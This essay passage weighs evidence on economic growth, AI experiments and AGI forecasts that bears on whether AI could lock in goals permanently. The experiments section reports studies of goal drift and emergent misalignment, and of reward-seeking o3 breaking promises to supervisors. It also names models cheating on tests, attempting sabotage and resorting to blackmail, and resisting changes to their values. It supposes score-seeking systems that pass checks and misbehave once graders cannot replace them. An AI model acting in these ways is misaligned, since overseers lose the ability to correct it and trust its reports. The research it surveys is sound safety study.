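The oldest of these figures is close to guesswork. Nobody counted people 10,000 years ago, and published estimates of the world's population then range from about one million to ten million. Economists estimate output by multiplying a population estimate by an assumed income near subsistence. Still, growth must have been slow for most of history. If average annual income was $1,000 in today's money in 1800 and had grown by 2 percent a year for two centuries, it would have been $19 in 1600, which nobody can live on. Assadi relies on a similar argument from the economist Lant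 Pritchett, and it works even though the data are poor.

The shape of the growth curve is harder to establish than the fact that it rose. Michael Kremer (1993) found that population had grown faster the larger it was. If that pattern continued, population would become infinite at a definite date. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a related model with random shocks to 12,000 years of estimated output, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that the early data are too poor to support such a curve and fit just as well with long periods of roughly steady growth and a few jumps, such as the industrial revolution. On that view, another jump is possible, but we can't predict its date from the earlier record.

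Projections from curves like these have also failed. Thorstad cites a 1960 projection that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but birth rates may have fallen below replacement that year.

Falling birth rates explain that failure. For most of history, a richer society supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which made the society richer. This loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. World population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, and growth in output has not sped up since then. AI could restore the loop, because a richer society could build more machines that do research whether or not anyone wanted more children.

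In a simple economic model, full automation alone produces steady growth, whether fast or slow. Suppose machines can do all work, so output depends only on the stock of machines. Society reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. If machines produce a third of their own value annually, the economy grows by an ordinary 3.3 percent a year (0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05). If they produce their full value, it grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in under four years. Growth keeps accelerating only if the machines also do research that makes later machines more productive, and if new ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

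Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explored such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) and found that explosive growth is possible in theory, but that a few essential tasks that resist automation can hold it back. Automation has worked like that so far. As Assadi notes, it created new jobs and raised the value of work that machines couldn't do, so wages rose. William Nordhaus (2021) searched economic data for early signs of explosive growth, such as a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and concluded that most were absent and a singularity was not near. Those data mostly predate today's AI systems. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides and judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but too uncertain for anyone to be confident of it.

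The long record of growth offers only two accelerations as evidence about AI, farming and industry, and the second could hardly have happened without the first. The record makes a third acceleration less surprising, but it gives no reason to think that anyone's goals would direct it. Farming spread whether people wanted it or not, and industry gave its first adopters the means to conquer many of those who had not yet industrialized.

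## What experiments on AI systems show about stable and inherited goals

Unlike the farmers and emperors of the historical record, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) don't age, and researchers can copy them, restore them to an earlier state and retrain them as often as they like. Experiments on these models can therefore test parts of the claim that researchers can't test with historical evidence, though over hours instead of centuries.

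### Do models have consistent values?

An AI system can keep its values for a long time only if it has fairly consistent values to begin with. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time. The team asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

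If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle, so they don't rank the three options. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models' choices formed cycles less than 1 percent of the time.

The team then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly a model favoured it. Larger models made choices that fitted these numbers better. They also tended to rate a gamble at about the average of its possible results, as a consistent decision-maker would. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60 percent of the time, so the rankings only partly predict free choices.

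Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dispute that surveys can measure a model's values this reliably. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with how the questions were presented. Mazeika and colleagues average over some of these variations, including the order of the options. Averaging gives a steadier ranking but can hide how much a single answer depends on the wording.

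In the most widely repeated result, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Researchers calculated this ratio from utilities fitted to the model's choices rather than asking for it directly. This creates another difficulty, because a large ratio may mean either that a model strongly favours one group or that it barely responds to the number of lives. Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 56 percent of the time, and also picks ten American lives over one American life 56 percent of the time. If its answers are equally noisy throughout, the fitted utilities will make ten American lives equal to one Japanese life, even though the model was close to indifferent in both comparisons.

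One of the team's tests bears on Christiano's argument about patience. The models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Mazeika and colleagues point out that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it can lead an agent to abandon its plans. Suppose an agent values a reward at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay). Offered $1,000 in five years or $1,500 in six, it will choose the larger sum. Five years later it will take the $1,000 instead, because $1,500 a year away is then worth only $682 to it. Christiano's patient agent would have to avoid such reversals. GPT-4o may only have been imitating people, who often discount the future hyperbolically too.

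Hanson predicts that evolved descendants will value having descendants. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a similar value in AI models by scoring outcomes on how much each would spread AI systems like the model being tested. The scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities for those outcomes, and in some models the correlation was above 50 percent. Mazeika and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. Stories about robots in the training data could produce such preferences without any selection for them.

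Larger models also had more similar utilities, probably because their makers train them on much of the same text. Such similarity would limit how much competition between models could change which values are common, since selection can't change the mix if every competitor has the same values. But it isn't evidence that reflection makes minds' values converge, because nobody had asked the models to reflect.

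Developers can change these preferences. When the team retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even in situations that the training hadn't covered. But larger models rated future changes to their values less favourably than smaller ones did, and models in other experiments have sometimes tried to prevent such changes.

### Do goals survive long tasks?

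Consistent answers to short questions don't show that a model will stick to a goal while it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, to maximize profit or to minimize the companies' carbon emissions. News stories and emails from clients then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

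The drift score measured how much less of its budget a model put into the right stocks under pressure than when left alone, so a drop from 80 percent to 60 percent scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, profit-seeking models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and emission-cutting models between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's one and only goal.

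Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. An email about helping pension funds swayed the models more than a blunt demand. Some of the drift may therefore have been a return to older values, as happens to the charitable foundation in Christiano's example.

A second set-up is closer to what a patient agent would have to do. The models had to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice when that stage was over and return to their real goal. If one of Christiano's patient agents never returned to its goal, competition would in effect have replaced that goal, even though no rival had beaten the agent.

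GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in the test, still returned to its goal after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

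A perfect record over 240 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2 percent, because a model with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of completing them all without an error. Its chance of completing a thousand more without an error would be only about four in a million. These calculations assume that the runs are equally hard and independent, but even so, such tests are far from being able to establish the low failure rates that a million-year institution would need.

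Length alone didn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking stage with the same token repeated thousands of times, the models mostly stayed close to their goal. When they replaced the models' own earlier actions with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. This suggests models copy the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

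Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. Each newer model then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, along with the record of its drifting trades. Several models that had been steady on their own continued its drift. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had already failed to switch back after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the existing investments unchanged.

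Another of their tests shows that a model can keep pursuing a goal for reasons that have little to do with protecting it. After a model had sought profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its instructions so that they appeared to have called for low emissions from the start. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went on seeking profit, while a version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting mostly switched. The models that didn't switch may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. An institution that mistook this for loyalty would have trouble when it needed its machines to follow a new instruction.

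The drift in these tests came from the record, not from changes in the models, so resets should remove it. But voting might not help, because copies that read the same record could all repeat the same mistake. The tests are also narrow. Menon and colleagues used ten random variations of the trading game, and an inherited record had a quite different effect in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. Both studies gave models their goals through instructions, so neither shows how well a model keeps goals acquired in training.

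### Do values survive further training?

A system that serves for decades will need to learn new skills, and training it in one skill can also change its unrelated behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

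The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model that did show the effect seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would deceive its users, not only how to write flawed programs.

Models that learn to cheat on real coding tasks can change in a similar way. Some went on to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although nobody trained them to do either. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions then improved their behaviour in chats, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. A test that resembled the safety training would have missed this.

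These experiments are good evidence that today's models don't keep their goals separate from the rest of their processing. Training a model to behave badly on one kind of task can also change how it treats people in other situations. Goal drift would be much easier to prevent if the goals were stored separately.

The damage can be easy to repair. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. The effects of training in good traits can also spread. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the models improved on most of more than 50 other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, which also became better at resisting users who tried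 to push it into playing a harmful character. Their results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because their training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model chose its own rewards, so nobody outside the model decided which values to reinforce. Qwen3.5-2B scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, and training made highly scored answers more likely. Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, using two versions of the request for a score. Every run started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but all 60 ended up somewhat different. One model became a party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another praised its own answers as deserving full marks.

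Zhong's runs diverged much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's two walkers, but the model was hardly reflecting. It was tiny by current standards and had no way to check whether its scores made sense, and Zhong calls the experiment a toy project. Still, the experiment shows that small accidents early in training can have large effects when nothing outside the system corrects them.

### Do successors inherit traits?

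An exact copy of a model inherits all of its traits, but it is harder to predict what a new version will inherit. Companies often train new models partly on the outputs of older ones. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this training can pass on traits that nobody can see in the outputs.

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student, which had the same starting parameters as the teacher, then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often, rising from 12 percent of the time to over 60 percent for GPT-4.1 nano. A teacher trained to misbehave could pass on misbehaviour in the same way.

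A model with only two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on number questions is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. The student starts with both parameters at 0, while the teacher has a = 0 and b = 1, so the teacher's output on number questions is 1. Training the student to match that output raises a and b equally, because both affect it equally, until each is 0.5. The student has then acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls without training on anything about owls. If that liking depended instead on a third parameter that didn't affect the number answers, the student would acquire none of it.

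The same condition seems to matter in real models with billions of parameters, where the transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two had the same starting point, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) narrows the result further. It argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Researchers have reproduced the effect in open models made by Alibaba and Google, but the most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. If LoRA is responsible, developers could avoid this form of inheritance by training all the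 parameters.

Unwanted inheritance also occurs in commercial AI. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call three traits of Google's Gemini hereditary. Some versions expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the training examples that showed these traits worked surprisingly badly as a remedy.

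Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, the older model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the questions did not. The teacher had less influence on the negative emotions. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the examples carry the traits. They see one advantage in this kind of inheritance, since once developers get a good trait into a teacher, it becomes easier to pass on to later models.

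Given these findings, an agent that wants loyal successors may not have to spell out all its values, since a successor trained on its outputs could pick up some of them anyway. But the successor could also pick up flaws, and nobody could rule them out by reading the training data. The agent would have to test how the successor behaved, which is the hard part of checking. Automatic inheritance may also be weakest when a successor has a completely new design, which is when the risk of losing the original values is greatest.

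### Does selection shape behaviour?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built a small artificial population that meets Lewontin's conditions. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice that amount. The agents did best as a group if they all gave, but an individual agent gained from giving only if later partners rewarded it for its reputation.

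The better-scoring half of the agents survived to the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each generation played the game twice, so that agents wouldn't survive just because they happened to receive in the last round.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and ended up much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, while GPT-4o groups did worst. Letting agents pay to punish others helped Claude's groups do even better but didn't help the other two. Results also varied between groups using the same model, depending partly on how the first generation behaved.

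Selection among agents can therefore favour cooperation, as Schwitzgebel expects, rather than the selfishness that Hendrycks fears, when agents know one another's reputations. But all three models are long out of date, and the experiment was closer to breeding than to natural selection, because the researchers set the rules, told the agents what would decide survival, and passed on written strategies without changing the models. The researchers also gave every agent the same goal, so the game shows that competition can favour one kind of model over another but doesn't show that it can favour particular final goals. If the winning kind of model also had unusual values, those values could spread with it.

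Training applies a different kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

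Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what it believes its grader wants. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If the two copies then differed in the direction of what each had learned the grader wanted, the model was following the grader.

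In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, had similar results.

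The team also measured harmless choices, such as whether a model put text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in disputes that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone. To check the method, the team trained three other models to please a known authority. The test mostly identified the right one, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader in three of four kinds of task.

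Further support came from models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

However, the increase over o3's training was clear in two of the four main kinds of coding task and mixed in the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

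Whether reward-seeking spreads in a training run may depend on how varied the tasks are. Suppose a narrow trick adds 10 points on one kind of task and nothing elsewhere, while working out what the grader rewards adds 1 point on every kind. With five kinds of task in equal numbers, the trick adds 2 points on average and is the better strategy. With 50 kinds, the trick adds only 0.2 points on average, a fifth of what working out the grader's criteria adds.

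*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Teun van der Weij and co-authors develop a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The paper separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common and tests the results on real training runs. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

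A model whose goal is to do what its developers want can also do well across many environments. Variety can favour reward-seeking over this goal only if graders sometimes reward something other than what the developers want, or if reward-seeking is easier to learn. Better graders would weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, but a model that already sought reward would score perfectly with a perfect grader, so training would not push it to change.

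These results support Harris's mathematical model more than Boudry and Friederich's optimism about domestication. OpenAI had full control over which versions of o3 it kept and copied, and a trait it didn't want still became stronger. But OpenAI could have withheld those versions from the public or trained them further, so this isn't evidence that the trait would survive a breeder who had learned to look for it.

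### Systems built for long-term stability

Nobody designed these models to keep the same goals for centuries. Developers want models they can improve and customers can adapt, so they deliberately make today's models easy to change. A company that cared only about stability could freeze a model's parameters to prevent later training from changing them. It could also clear the model's record after every task. Goal drift in a stock-trading game without such safeguards is weak evidence of how often a well-supervised system would fail.

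But a frozen model would soon be out of date, and its owners would have to update it by retraining it or giving it long records to read. The experiments changed models' behavior in these same two ways. Newer models handle long records much better than 2024 models did, so giving a model records may become safe before retraining does.

The evidence on decoupling is thinner. To test it, researchers would have to let agents with different long-term goals compete for resources and see whether the mix of goals changed. The trading games test only one requirement, that an agent can put off its goal and come back to it. The best models have improved quickly at this. None of these agents had to design a successor or protect its goal from a rival trying to change it.

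More capable systems may also be harder to test. An institution that wanted loyal judges would probably try many candidates and keep those that passed every check, but candidates that only sought good scores would pass along with the loyal ones. Højmark and colleagues could tell the two kinds apart because the models they tested accepted invented documents about what their grader wanted. A score-seeking system intelligent enough to govern might recognise such documents as part of a test, and it would have no reason to keep behaving well once its graders could no longer replace it.

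## Forecasts of whether and when it could happen

Experiments on today's models can't show when AGI will arrive, so people rely mostly on forecasts. Nearly all of these concern only the first of the four propositions behind the claim, that AGI will arrive this century. Few surveys have included a question about whether the shift in control would be permanent.

### Surveys of experts

Researchers have polled experts about human-level AI for more than fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from the early 1970s that also asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In a poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 percent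 of respondents thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought it would take more than fifty years.

In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. They received 170 responses from 549 invitations. The median estimates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance.

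These dates depend heavily on who was surveyed. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from attendees of two AGI conferences, who already thought AGI worth pursuing. Among the 29 highly cited AI researchers who replied, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050. The conference group also gave a 90 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, while the highly cited researchers gave 50 percent.

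The research project AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare results from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 with those of a 2016 survey. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The date for a 50 percent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which took place after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

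The same surveys asked when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Jobs are made up of tasks, so this should happen by the time machines can do every task. Yet the 2023 respondents put the 50 percent date for jobs at 2116, 69 years after their date for tasks. AGI this century is therefore likely going by their answers about tasks, but slightly less likely than not going by their answers about jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap.

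Smaller changes in wording mattered too. The survey gave half the respondents three probabilities and asked for the matching years. It gave the other half three years and asked for probabilities. The 50 percent date for automating every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second, a bigger difference than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. The method of combining thousands of answers into one forecast also has a strong effect, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

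A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), took place in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of the professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80 percent. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 percent and expected it in 2047 if it happened.

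The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. If we include that chance, the probability that it happens by 2050 is about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and the date by which it is 50 percent likely moves to the late 2050s.

| Survey year | What machines must be able to do | 50 percent date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
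| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when they are made, and three of these five do. The sharp change between 2022 and 2023 is harder to dismiss, because the question and the kind of respondent stayed the same. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours looked at five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates, though none seemed especially reliable.

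### People who expect it soon

In his essay on the three impacts of machine intelligence, Christiano gave human-level AI "more than a 1-in-5 chance" of arriving in his lifetime. In another version of the essay, the figure is 1 in 4. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy.

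A reader of the essay objected that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expected growth to accelerate enormously, but 30-year American government bonds paid little. Another reader answered that betting on such a boom would tie up money for decades, so few people try to correct the price. In that case, low rates are mostly evidence that the prediction was unpopular.

In 2025, MacAskill estimated in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years was over 1 in 3. Some forecasters now expect one much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI,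 even if those researchers were the best in the world. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-times speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive forecast. They acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

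Such forecasts can change direction quickly. FutureSearch notes that two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier at the start of 2026. They may well have been right to revise each time, but anyone who had planned around one of those dates would soon have had to change their plans.

### People who expect it later, or not in this form

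The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if its methods improve quickly, and they expect people to be able to control the change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the time people need to change how they work. Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity much, partly because factories had to change their layout to use it well. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One American tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

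Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the second proposition, that AGI would gain most of the power to shape events. They argue that a system can be very capable without having much power, and that people can limit its access, monitor it and check its work. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this control. They think companies have commercial reasons to keep control, since unreliable AI is bad for business, and that regulation can give them more reasons. This conflicts with the view of Hendrycks and of Kulveit and colleagues that competition would push companies to give up control. On the normal-technology view, the future would remain about as open as it is now.

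In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. This narrows the dispute considerably, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI is coming soon but don't claim that its effects would be small.

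Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait, but he thinks machines will eventually do all human work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A forecast of 2040 now counts as a long timeline, though in spring 2026 the median expert's date for a less demanding standard was 2050.

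Patel's forecast had just moved the other way. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

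### How the forecasts compare with events

That progress surprised almost everyone who had made a forecast. The seven Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematics questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In the 2024 survey reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected faster progress, giving a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the one on the equations that describe how fluids flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

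Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had put the chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

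Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to score 33 percent on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030, but a model did so soon after the survey closed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a more general measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale, has also risen quickly, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, ahead of that trend.

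The length of the tasks AI can finish is also growing faster than experts expected. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that METR's time horizon for software tasks, at 80 percent reliability, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed, and in October Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of the year looked on track. Reaching six hours by then would mean a doubling roughly every eight months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around April 2027. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

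Other forecasts were too fast or about right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. Those forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030.

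Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy on those benchmarks gives little reason to favor 2030. Two people can agree on every benchmark score for the next three years and still differ by decades on AGI if they disagree about how well benchmark scores reflect the ability to do real work, which is largely what Erdil and Lifland disagree about.

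The mathematical results are some evidence on this point too. Todd had expected AI to be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers, and the new proofs are strong evidence against that. Mathematics is still a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, so developers can easily tell good answers from bad ones and use that to train the AI. Nobody can check a plan for running a hospital in the same way. OpenAI's model also failed on most of what it tried. By October it had solved hundreds of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

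Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks better outside the laboratories. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment so far. AI assisted with about 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters expected but still a small share. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

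So the last two years support both the people who expected fast progress in capability and those who expected slow adoption. AI companies, however, adopt their own tools almost immediately, with few of the safety rules that slow adoption in hospitals, and METR's estimate suggests that this has already sped up their research. If that industry alone can produce AGI, slow adoption elsewhere may do little to delay AGI, though it could still delay the transfer of power that the second proposition requires.

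### Forecasts of permanent change

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked the survey question closest to one about a permanent shift in control. According to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, and it was the same when the question covered only the next hundred years. Respondents may have thought that all the danger lay in that period, or they may have given the same small number without thinking much about the timeframe.

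Neither answer can be turned into a probability for the claim. Someone who expected a kindly world government to keep its values for a million years would answer close to zero, even though that outcome would make the claim true. Someone who expected competition among machines to permanently disempower people would give a high number, even though selection would then still control the future. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how much of the 5 percent applies to each.

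Surveys about the size of AI's impact don't help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average 11 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as the rise of humans. But the rise of humans did not stop natural selection, and AI could matter that much without settling what comes later.

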